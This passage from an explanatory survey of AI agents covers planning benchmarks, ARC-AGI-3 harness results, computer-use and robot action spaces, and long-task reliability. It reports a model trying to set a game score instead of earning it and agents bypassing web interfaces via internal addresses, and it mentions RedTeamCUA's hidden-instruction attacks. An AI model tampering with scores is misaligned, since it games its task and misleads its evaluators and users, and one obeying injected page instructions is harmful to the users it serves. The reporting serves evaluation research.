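Next they enlarged one component at a time and fitted the success rate y to the model's size x with y = α log(x) + β. The slope α was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. Enlarging all three together gave a slope of 15.6, slightly less than for the planner alone. Bigger actors presumably do no harm, so a difference this small is probably noise. The fit also uses only a handful of models, and the size of one is a guess. But the gap between the planner and the memory manager is too wide to dismiss as noise.

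Finally, they trained only the planner, on 320 tasks. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average success across nine groups of web tasks rose from 27.4 to 35.1 percent. The average gain was about 10 points on the four websites used in training and about 6 points on the five groups of unfamiliar tasks, so some of what the planner learned carried over to new tasks.

These are old models, though, and the single models had only screenshots and no tools. Gemini, the strongest of the three, gained least from the split. Current models probably already do much of this planning in their own reasoning and would gain even less.

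### When every constraint has to hold

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests problems like the business trip, with its one budget and two bookings, on a larger scale. In 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, an agent has to write a multi-day itinerary, accurate to the minute, from a database with an average of 7,708 records. Another 120 tasks ask it to fill a shopping cart. The researchers adjusted the data so that each task has exactly one best solution. Some constraints are in the request, such as a three-star hotel with a washing machine. The agent discovers others only while searching, such as a museum that is closed that day or a flight with two seats left for four people.

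Code checks the results. For travel plans, it checks eight aspects of common sense, including opening hours, travel times and correct sums, and then checks whether the plan meets all of the user's wishes.

GPT-5.2 did best, with a composite score of 85.8 percent for travel, which includes partial credit. Only 35.0 percent of its itineraries were correct in every respect. On average, it passed each common-sense aspect 88.5 percent of the time, and it met the user's wishes 83.3 percent of the time. If these results were independent, 31 percent of itineraries would be entirely correct, which is close to the actual figure. In shopping, it got 54.2 percent of carts entirely right.

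With reasoning switched off, the same model produced a fully correct itinerary 0.4 percent of the time. With reasoning on, it reached 35 percent, making about 224 tool calls per trip. The scores date from January 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the most common problem was fitting the parts of a plan together. For example, the agent scheduled overlapping activities or missed the cheapest combination of items and coupons. Occasionally it copied information incorrectly, such as writing down 150 yuan for a price it had found to be 100.

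### Games without instructions

In all these tasks, the agent knows what the user wants and what its tools do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small games made by an in-house studio, gives the agent neither piece of information. Twenty-five of the games are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and used for a competition.

Each game presents a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has some subset of five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. The player isn't told what the keys do, what the shapes mean or how to win, and so has to explore, form a model of the rules, work out the goal and then plan a route to it. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine the rules learned earlier. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so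 a player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and other agents. To limit luck, they also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So the often-repeated claim that "humans can solve 100 percent" means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, says people reliably score above 90 percent, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

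The score depends on efficiency. For each level l, the designers rank the people who completed it by number of actions and take the upper-median player, say the third of five, as the baseline h_l. An agent that completes the level in a_l actions scores

S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²)

and a level it does not complete scores zero. (This is the version in *Schema* (2026). The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper puts the cap inside the square, which contradicts the paper's own statement that a level can score at most 115 percent.) Later levels count for more. If a game has n levels and the agent completes the first k, its score is

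E = min( Σ_{l≤k} l / Σ_{l≤n} l , Σ_{l≤k} l·S_l / Σ_{l≤n} l )

and the benchmark score is the average over all games. An agent that finishes four levels of six at exactly human speed scores 10/21, or 48 percent. If it finishes all six but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline, it scores 25 percent. Only actions in the game count, so a model may reason for as long as it likes between moves.

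### From half a percent to 99.9

At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April revision of the ARC Prize paper reports a best score at release of 0.50 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6. Alberto reports 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, and on 3 September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent for Astra. ARC Prize measured Astra's score with its standard harness, which gives every company's model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes.

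ARC Prize also ran Astra in a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. Astra scored 99.9 percent in that harness.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, standard harness (thousand dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
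| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

OpenAI had explained most of the difference in July, when it complained about GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move without its earlier plan. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much output.

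Retained reasoning can't fully explain Astra's results, however. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised its score from 35.2 to 96.7 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above Astra's best result in the standard harness. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of 99.9 percent for Astra with 7.8 percent for Sol, which used figures from different harnesses. In the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra.

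François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, objects to harnesses built for its games but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That distinction seems right. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another, which suggests that its makers had supplied part of the solution. The adapter contains no strategy for the games, so its 99.9 percent score is good evidence of what the product can do, though the standard score is better for comparing models.

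With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept compact, algebra-like notes on where objects were and which moves should follow. When ARC Prize let it run code in another harness, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, others to handle combat and patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. This is planning with a world model, but Astra wrote the model as a program during the game.

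### What the games leave out

The test reveals little about how well models see, because OpenAI notes that they receive each frame as text, whereas people see a picture. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that a harness could equally supply images, lists of objects or only the changes since the last move. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims that results on the benchmark depend on perception rather than planning. The ARC Prize paper had argued the reverse, because Opus 4.6 could solve a game in the existing format once it had a good strategy. But a single strategy worked on one game and failed on another, so the evidence doesn't settle why it failed.

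A more serious doubt is that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles, since it developed the model after the format became public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game with an unfamiliar combination of rules. Ning says these results are consistent with training on the genre, though his test can't show whether Anthropic did this. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out even later. The semi-private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so practice on similar games should help less than it did on earlier ARC tests, but it could still teach a model how to approach them.

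By November, some of the work had moved to the competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest platform. Systems in the competition must run offline on one graphics processor and finish within nine hours. Astra's runs on the semi-private games cost at least $17,000 each.

### Has AGI arrived?

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said "AGI has arrived." Greg Brockman of OpenAI spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, quotes both men and notes that neither defined AGI or offered a test for it. It says that no generally accepted test exists. It also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of these statements, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of a famous problem about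 the Navier–Stokes equations, but a different, unreleased model had produced it.

Without an agreed definition of AGI, experts can accept the same results and still disagree about whether it has arrived. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could attempt almost anything put into words. Joscha Bach, an early champion of the idea of AGI, wants a system that learns better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, another early champion, has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster.

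ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It expects a future AGI to solve these games in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent, and it had said at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

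ARC Prize also stresses that the games are narrow. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal that its designer chose. When an agent guesses the goal correctly and reaches it, the level ends, which confirms the guess. Astra has therefore shown that it can discover a goal someone else has set, in a small environment with this kind of confirmation. Choosing a worthwhile goal without such confirmation is a different ability. ARC Prize says it is now exploring how to test open-ended innovation.

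## How the system acts: clicks, code and robot movements

Planning ends in a decision such as "submit the claim", which the harness has to turn into an action on a computer or in the physical world.

### One action from start to finish

Take the moment when the expense agent submits the form. The model's output contains a structured call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that a program can read:

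{"action": "click", "x": 1400, "y": 700}

The harness reads the call and checks that "click" is in the action space and that the point lies on the screen. Many harnesses also check permissions, and ask the user before submitting, paying for or deleting anything. If the call passes, the harness sends the operating system a mouse press and release, and the browser reacts as if a person had clicked. The harness then waits a moment, takes a new screenshot and adds it to the history as o_{t+1}.

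Each stage can fail. If the model gets the format wrong, nothing happens. If the harness takes the screenshot too early, the model sees the old page and may click again. A correctly formatted call can also result from an attacker's instructions. RedTeamCUA, a security test, hides such instructions in the pages and messages that an agent reads. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Qwen-CUA* that these attacks succeeded 16.4 percent of the time against their own computer-use model and 0.7 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. A format check can't catch such a call, so the harness would have to consider what the action does.

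The agent could also submit the claim through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange requests directly. It would send the amount, date and category, and receive a claim number or an error message. Some APIs let the sender attach a unique number to each request, and they ignore any repeat with the same number. The agent could then retry without the risk of claiming the same dinner twice, which it could not do on the frozen web page.

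A robot's action takes up time. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, a survey that compares computer-using agents with robots, describe a single task-level action a_k, such as "put the receipt in the folder", as turning into a control signal u(t) that runs from time t_k to t_{k+1}. The conversion depends on the robot's body. So does the check, because an action is feasible only if

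Γ_geo ≤ 0, Γ_dyn ≤ 0, Γ_safe ≤ 0 and τ_exec ≤ τ_max

The first three terms measure whether the movement exceeds what the robot can reach without a collision, what its motors can do, and how much risk the setting allows. The last compares the time the movement needs with the time available. The robot calculates these terms from its own estimate of the scene, so a movement can pass every check and still hit a glass that the camera missed.

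### Three action spaces compared

| | Mouse and keyboard | Code and APIs | Physical movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow: the model has to look again after every click or short series of clicks | Fast: one script can perform hundreds of operations | The body and the objects set the pace, and the controller has to keep up with them |
| Precision | Exact for typed text, approximate for clicks and drags | Exact, if the software accepts the values | Depends on sensors, calibration and grip |
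| Coverage | Almost any program with a screen | Only software that offers an API or accepts scripts | Only what this body can reach and handle |
| Undoing a mistake | Easy in a draft, hard after "Submit" or "Pay" | Easy with a backup, but one command can damage many files | Often impossible, so the agent has to repair what it can |

A model works much faster when it can take several actions between looks at the screen. Bai and colleagues' model, which sends one mouse or keyboard action per turn, averaged 219 turns per task on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks. GPT-5.5, which can send several actions at once, averaged 84. But when a model sends several clicks together, the later ones depend on a prediction of how the earlier ones will change the screen.

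### The same Mac, with and without code

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent benefits from having more than a mouse and keyboard. The researchers wrote or adapted 169 tasks for macOS, Apple's desktop operating system, and made four versions of each with different wording, names and dates. The resulting 676 tasks cover 25 applications, and about 60 percent involve both the screen and the command line, where users type instructions as text. An agent has at most 50 steps. Scripts then inspect the files, settings and application data, so the agent's route doesn't affect its grade.

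The study compared three harnesses. The plainest gives the model screenshots and accepts only mouse and keyboard actions. AgentS3 divides the work among several agents and combines screen control with code. OpenClaw runs on the Mac itself, where the model can use the command line and AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling applications. It also includes a library of "skills", prepared recipes for particular jobs.

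| Model | Tasks | Screen only (%) | AgentS3 (%) | OpenClaw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All | 39.2 | 66.9 | 73.7 |
| | With a recipe | 55.9 | 84.3 | 89.4 |
| | Without a recipe | 16.2 | 48.8 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | All | 58.4 | 58.9 | 60.7 |
| | With a recipe | 67.6 | 72.6 | 77.9 |
| | Without a recipe | 45.6 | 41.9 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All | 34.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 |
| | With a recipe | 50.5 | 70.2 | 80.6 |
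| | Without a recipe | 13.8 | 37.5 | 43.1 |

Claude in OpenClaw had the best result of any combination, at 73.7 percent, but it solved only 58.6 percent of tasks on all four attempts. It averaged 8.6 steps, compared with 27.1 when using the screen alone, but the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $1.35 because the model had to read more text.

Fu and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lead mainly to the recipes. On tasks without one, five of the eight models tested in all three harnesses did worse in OpenClaw than with the screen alone. But two of those five were small InternVL models that scored zero on every task in OpenClaw because they never wrote a call in the right format. The explanation also doesn't fit Claude, which scored 33.5 points higher in OpenClaw than with the screen alone on tasks with a recipe and 29.4 points higher on tasks without one. Gemini's advantage in OpenClaw was also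 about the same in both groups. For Claude, only OpenClaw's lead over AgentS3 disappeared on tasks without recipes, going from five points ahead to three behind.

For GPT-5.4, the recipes turned a deficit of 12 points into a lead of 10. This is probably because GPT-5.4 was already much better at using a mouse than the other two, so it had less to gain from bypassing the screen. Tasks without recipes were also harder in every harness, so Claude's fall from 89.4 to 45.6 percent greatly overstates how much a recipe helps.

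The same pattern appears in the 140 tasks that span several applications. Claude completed 20.7 percent of them with the screen alone and 63.6 percent in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.4 fell from 48.6 to 45.0 percent. These tasks give partial credit through checkpoints, about four per task on average. The two InternVL models scored 4.9 percent in partial credit in OpenClaw without doing anything, because some checkpoints only test whether the agent left other files alone.

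Screen control has improved since then. In their own tests on MacAgentBench, Bai and colleagues measured 69.2 percent for their model, 66.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 58.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, all using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The best of these scores is within five points of the one Opus 4.6 reached with the help of scripts and recipes. Newer models would presumably also do better in OpenClaw.

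### Do agents avoid the interface?

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents mostly bypass the screen because they are bad at using it. Its examples come from OSWorld 2.0. Asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the internal address that accepts reservations and sent a reservation directly to it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus both bought a train ticket in a similar way. GPT-5.5 also wrote a Python script to combine two images in the editor GIMP. In a task that involved playing a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set its score to 150 instead of earning it.

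Steelman Labs objects that taking a website apart is harder than clicking a button, so these detours use up reasoning that the task needs. They can also have side effects, because nobody designed the software for such use. The company says models lack the basic skill and cites WebGames, a set of simple web tasks that need ordinary reaction times and mouse control. People succeed more than 95 percent of the time, and models do far worse. Steelman Labs is developing a separate model for fast mouse and keyboard control, so it has a commercial reason to present weak control as the main bottleneck.

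Some of the four examples are worse than others. Combining two images with a script is fine if the picture comes out right, and plenty of professionals would work that way. Sending a reservation straight to the server may skip a page the user cares about, such as the cancellation terms. Changing the score is cheating, since the point was to play. A grader that checks only the final state could pass all four.

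Bai and colleagues argue that code is the better way to do much of this work, because screen control is slow and costly when a command would do. They would use screen control only for software that offers no other option. But a model also has to switch between the two at the right times. When they added a command line to their own model on MyPCBench, a test built around one user's files and accounts, the average number of turns fell from 64 to 49, but the score also dropped from 58.7 to 55.1. The older Qwen3.7 lost almost ten points. They think training can fix this, which is plausible because they had trained their model only on screen control.

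Steelman Labs also calls larger models and more tokens a dead end, which looks too pessimistic for ordinary screens. On the desktop test OSWorld-Verified, the human comparison group scored 72.4 percent, Qwen3.7 scored 73.3 and its successor scored 86.2. Both models used the same cycle of screenshot and action. Among other changes, the developers trained the successor on about 40,000 tasks that a program could check and on recordings of people at work. A version with over a trillion parameters added only 1.4 points.

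The criticism is much stronger for interfaces that move. A model that takes one screenshot per turn can't follow a moving target, however well it reasons. Chen and colleagues describe one remedy, ShowUI-π, in which a small component uses a stream of screenshots to steer the cursor continuously during a drag. The method comes from robotics.

### From camera images to motor commands

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in camera images, an instruction and usually the current positions of the robot's joints, and returns motor commands. Developers typically start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it on demonstrations, in which people steer a robot by remote control while software records the images and movements.

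For a Franka, a robot arm common in research, each command is eight numbers, seven for the joints and one for the gripper. RT-2, an early VLA from Google, produced its commands as tokens, the way a language model produces words. This is simple, but each number has to come from a fixed list. If a joint turns through 180 degrees and the list has 256 entries, the steps are 0.7 degrees apart, or about 7 millimetres at the end of a 60-centimetre arm, which is too coarse to insert a plug.

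Many newer models produce continuous numbers for a whole stretch of movement, called a chunk. One method is flow matching, used in the model π0. Let A be a demonstrated chunk and ε a chunk of random numbers. Training mixes the two in varying proportions,

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1

and adjusts a network v_θ to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration, given the observation o and the goal g. It does so by minimising

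E ‖ v_θ(A_τ, τ, o, g) − (A − ε) ‖²

To move the robot, the model starts with pure noise and improves it in small steps of size δ until τ reaches 1:

A_{τ+δ} = A_τ + δ · v_θ(A_τ, τ, o, g)

The model starts from noise because a task often has several good solutions. If half the demonstrations reach around the left side of a bottle and half around the right, a model that learned the average would drive the hand into the bottle. Different starting noise produces a path around one side or the other.

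A chunk of 50 commands gives the Franka 400 numbers at once. If the robot carries out 50 commands a second, the chunk takes one second, and the robot acts on an old image during that time. Longer chunks give smoother movement but slower reactions. Some systems therefore compute the next chunk while the robot is carrying out the current one, and replace the remaining motion if the scene has changed.

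VLAs are quick, but a task such as clearing a kitchen also needs a plan. Large general models plan better but respond far too slowly to control a motor. Developers therefore combine the two, often calling the slow planner "System 2" and the fast controller "System 1", after the psychology of slow and fast thinking. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compares several ways to do this, for example with Astra as the planner and π0.5, a successor to π0, as the controller. In a closed loop, the controller proposes a movement and Astra reviews and corrects it before the robot moves. This worked much better than either Astra alone or a planner that gives no further supervision. It uses a great many tokens, but reviewing longer stretches of movement at once gives a better balance between token use and success.

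The choice of action space matters here too. Astra did worse when it had to set joint angles itself than when it could specify where the hand should go and have other software calculate the angles.

### Household planning with the hands taken care of

*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongAct, a benchmark that tests planning separately by making the movements easy. It has 300 tasks in simulated homes, with an average of nine goals each. One task is to prepare a desk for study with a laptop, a mug of writing utensils, a cup of coffee and the lamp switched on. The agent receives exact depth measurements and a map of which pixels belong to which object. It acts through 15 commands, including "move ahead", "pick" and "open", and the simulator handles the grip.

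The best agent ran GPT-5 in HoloMind, a harness with two levels of planning, a memory of where things are and a critic that checks progress. It met 59.0 percent of goals on average and completed 16.0 percent of whole tasks. A person controlling the simulated robot with a mouse and keyboard did much better, meeting 92.9 percent of goals and completing 66.7 percent of whole tasks, though the tasks are awkward even for people. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

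The harness again made a large difference. Qwen3-VL-32B alone met 6.1 percent of goals and finished no task, but in HoloMind it met 51.2 percent of goals and finished 15.0 percent of tasks. Without the critic, it met 29.2 percent of goals and used almost eight times as many manipulation steps, which suggests it kept repeating actions that had failed.

Zhu and colleagues had a language model sort the failures by cause. It attributed 46 percent to execution, 28 percent to planning and 26 percent to perception or memory. Execution led even though the test removes physical difficulties that real robots face, such as gripping an apple. The agent still has to turn "get the apple" into the right commands from the right spot, and facing the wrong way is enough to fail.

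### What real robots managed in 2026

The broadest independent evidence comes from *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by universities with partners including Hugging Face. Between 17 September and 28 October, its operators tested eight systems on physical robots in homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories. Five were VLAs and three were general AI agents with no training for the particular task. In each comparison, an operator ran two systems on the same robot with the same objects and instruction, without knowing which was which.

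In 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, the general agents rivalled the specialised vision-language-action models. This result only shows how the systems compare with each other, and Nguyen and colleagues report that all of them struggled to complete tasks reliably.

In a separate track, each VLA was trained on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, recorded where the test would take place. The models' ranking after this training varied from robot to robot, with an agreement score of 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Even with the demonstrations, no model completed any of the five tasks for the G1, a walking humanoid. The models' average progress on these tasks ranged from 13.3 to 23.2 percent. For a buyer who wants a humanoid to do housework, this result is probably better evidence than any video.

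Nguyen and colleagues call some videos of robots compelling, and cite demonstrations from Dyna Robotics, Sunday Robotics, Skild AI and Generalist AI. A demonstration shows that a robot did something at least once, in a setting the company chose, but not how often it fails. Nguyen and colleagues think reliability in real use has yet to be established.

Results that developers report on a public benchmark fall somewhere in between, because others can repeat the test. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that the StarVLA-α model succeeded 33.6 percent of the time on 11 tabletop tasks from RoboChallenge, which runs standard tests on physical robot arms. That is higher than the 12.7 percent for π0.5, but still far too low to be useful.

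The most impressive results come from simulation. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) cites an earlier test on RoboDojo, a benchmark built for trained robot models. Astra, which had no robot training, succeeded 22.5 percent of the time, more than any trained model then listed, but it almost never succeeded at tasks that needed precision. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, it reached 81.9 percent after studying the training demonstrations and writing itself notes and small programs. It could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, because Astra often noticed a failed attempt and tried something else.

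This approach works much less well outside the simulator. The same team tried Astra on eight physical robot configurations, including a humanoid and arms with different hands. It did well at picking things up from a table but had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. Demonstrations were expensive to collect. Extra attempts helped less than in simulation, because motors have limits, a bad attempt can be dangerous, and the surroundings can change in the meantime. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), which tested four multimodal models on another benchmark, also lists high costs and long waits for each response as limits on practical use.

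### After a physical mistake

Chen and colleagues examine what changes when an agent moves from a computer to a robot. Both kinds of agent follow the same loop, in which they have to combine incomplete evidence, divide a goal into parts, reject steps that can't work and link words to exact places. ShowUI-π shows that even the methods for generating movement can transfer from one field to the other. But a robot loses the help that software gives, because a computer can often report its exact state, replay an action or confirm that the action succeeded.

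Recovery suffers most. Suppose a robot reaches for the paper receipt to file it and knocks over a glass of water. An agent that typed the wrong amount into a draft could restore the earlier version and continue with its plan. The robot has no earlier version to restore. It first has to find out what state the room is in now. Is the glass broken, and where is the water going? The receipt may be illegible, in which case the original goal is out of reach and the best remaining course is to save the other papers and tell someone. (Software has its own spilled glasses, such as a sent email or a completed payment, and Chen and colleagues are careful not to call digital actions reversible in general.)

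The robot also has to notice when something goes wrong. A grasp can look secure to the camera and still slip a second later. If an object ends up in the wrong place, the robot can't tell from that alone whether it misjudged the object's position, chose a poor plan or moved badly, and each mistake needs a different correction. Astra often failed to identify which condition of a task remained unmet or why an attempt had failed, and it could not reliably recover from irreversible failures. In a simulated household, it sometimes focused on the current step and forgot that it had left a refrigerator open.

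Of the 64 computer and robot benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined, only five score how well an agent predicts what an action will do, and only three score how well it judges whether an action worked. An agent that could do both would change its behaviour before the accident. In the receipt example, it would move the glass first. Chen and colleagues argue that a robot should consider how far it can reverse an action before taking it, and should treat asking for help as a legitimate plan.

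## How a long task stays on course: memory, checking and recovery

An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail most long tasks, because a single uncorrected error may spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and nobody repairs an error, the agent completes a task of n steps with probability

P = s^n

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes about 4 percent of its 318-step tasks, the length used in the screenshot calculation above. At 99.9 percent, it completes about 73 percent. To complete half, it would need a per-step success rate of 0.5^(1/318), or 99.78 percent, about one error in 460 steps.

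Now suppose the agent still makes one error in a hundred steps, but notices and repairs a share r of its errors. A step leaves lasting damage with probability (1 − s)(1 − r), so

P = (1 − (1 − s)(1 − r))^n

With s = 0.99 and r = 0.9, the expression in the outer brackets is 0.999, and the success rate rises from 4 to 73 percent. Repairing nine in ten errors raises the success rate exactly as much as making a tenth as many errors. Repair may also be easier, because developers can add checks to the harness without changing the model.

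### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats all steps as equally hard. If an agent always succeeds at 317 of a task's 318 steps but can't do the other one, perhaps because it involves a moving target, its average success rate per step is 99.7 percent. The formula then predicts that the agent will finish the task 37 percent of the time, when in fact it never will.

Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. If an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs in 2 percent of steps on the other half, its steps still succeed 99 percent of the time on average, but it completes about 50 percent of its tasks instead of 4 percent.

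Errors also tend to cause more errors. Once the expense agent has misread 48.60 as 43.60, the wrong figure goes into the form, the history and any summary of the history, and the agent relies on it in later steps. But many errors are harmless, such as a click on an empty part of the page. Repairs take extra steps that can also go wrong, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The half-life model applies the same arithmetic to working time instead of steps and has the same weaknesses.

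### Failing the same tasks again

Repeated attempts offer a simple test of whether an agent's successes are independent of each other. If every attempt at every task has the same independent chance p of success, the agent succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and in all k with probability p^k. Fu and colleagues reported both rates for k = 4 on MacAgentBench, the test of Mac tasks. Here are the rates for three models in the OpenClaw harness, next to what independence would predict.

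| Model | One try (%) | At least one of four, predicted (%) | Reported (%) | All four, predicted (%) | Reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 99.5 | 85.2 | 29.5 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.3 | 98.2 | 82.8 | 16.1 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.7 | 97.6 | 82.8 | 13.6 | 38.5 |

The three reported figures in each row come from the same model and harness, so differences in set-up can't explain the gap. The agents repeatedly fail some tasks and repeatedly succeed at others.

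The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of the benchmark's 169 original tasks, so the four "attempts" were probably the four versions of each task. If so, Claude succeeded at every version of 99 tasks, no version of 25 and some versions of the other 45, where its success rate was a little over half. Results might be even more consistent across repeats of an identical task. Trying again can help with the 45 mixed tasks, but for the 25 it never completed, Claude needs a different method, a tool it lacks or a better model.

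A few of the 25 may be grading errors. *Qwen-CUA* reports that the official evaluator gives no credit for any of the 12 clock tasks, which would correspond to three of the original 169. Fu and colleagues checked the logs of a full run by Claude in OpenClaw and found no wrong grades. The findings could differ because Fu and colleagues used virtual machines, while the Qwen team used physical Mac minis.

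GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on 140 tasks and Claude on 144, but GPT-5.4 succeeded every time on only 65, compared with Claude's 99. GPT-5.4 can do almost as many tasks as Claude but much less dependably, so it has more to gain from a good checker.

Succeeding at least once in several attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded and the failed ones have no lasting effects. An agent that needs four tries at an expense claim may leave three wrong claims in the queue. For most office work, it is better to measure whether the agent succeeds every time.

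*ShellBench* (2026) gave each agent three identical attempts at every task. The tasks were ordinary chores, such as reconciling expenses, in workspaces with a median of 188 files. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a 62.5 percent completion rate, according to Faisal (2026) in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*. It succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. If every attempt had an independent 62.5 percent chance of success, Astra would be expected to succeed all three times on about 24 percent of tasks.

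In some of the failures on ShellBench, agents seem to have lost track of a constraint during the task. In one task, they ignored the need to pick up a child from school in 79.5 percent of cases. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3 percent of cases. About a tenth of the attempts that otherwise produced the right result broke at least one safety requirement.

### Summarising what came before

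Agents usually keep a growing history inside the context window by replacing old parts with a summary. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that shortens the history at three points. When a tool returns a long web page, the harness keeps a summary and a limited stretch of the original text. When the whole history reaches 90 percent of its allowance, the model summarises the older turns but leaves the user's request and the most recent turns unchanged. At the end of each subtask, the harness passes on only the answer and the names of the files produced, discarding the clicks and searches that led to them. If the context still comes close to the hard limit, the harness applies a fixed rule to delete the least valuable history.

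Zheng and colleagues couldn't measure how much this contributes, because without it the agent overflowed its context or lost track of its work and failed to finish.

Summaries and hand-offs also lose information. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build other AI agents, examines a harness whose top-level agent passes coding work to a second agent, which sees only the first agent's messages and the files in the workspace. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent), the first agent had a necessary detail but never passed it on. The true rate is probably higher, because details that arrived after the code was written count as a different kind of error. Most of these losses occurred in compliance review, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44.

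Starting a fresh context from a summary removes clutter but may also remove essential details. This risk is hard to avoid completely because the model has to write the summary before it is clear which details will matter.

### Notes that lead back to the evidence

One remedy is to keep the originals on disk and write notes that say where to find them. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, built such a system for agents that work from images. They write the memory at step t as

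M_t = (E_t, I_t, C_t)

E_t is a store of episodes, each holding the images, actions, outcomes and other data from a stretch of time. I_t is an index with one line per episode, giving the time, the place (if any), the kind of action, a short description and the location of the files. The harness writes both automatically.

C_t consists of the files the agent writes for itself. One file holds local discoveries and another holds general rules about the environment. A folder contains procedures that worked and may work again. Another file, working.md, holds the current plan, open questions and whatever else the agent needs to resume after its context is cleared.

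To remember something, the agent first searches the index for what it needs, such as everything it did near certain coordinates. The search returns the matching lines in chronological order. The agent picks the lines that look useful and opens the original images, which it can enlarge or place beside the current view. In the game Minecraft, it can find an earlier visit to a cave by its coordinates and then use the stored picture to check whether it is in the same cave now.

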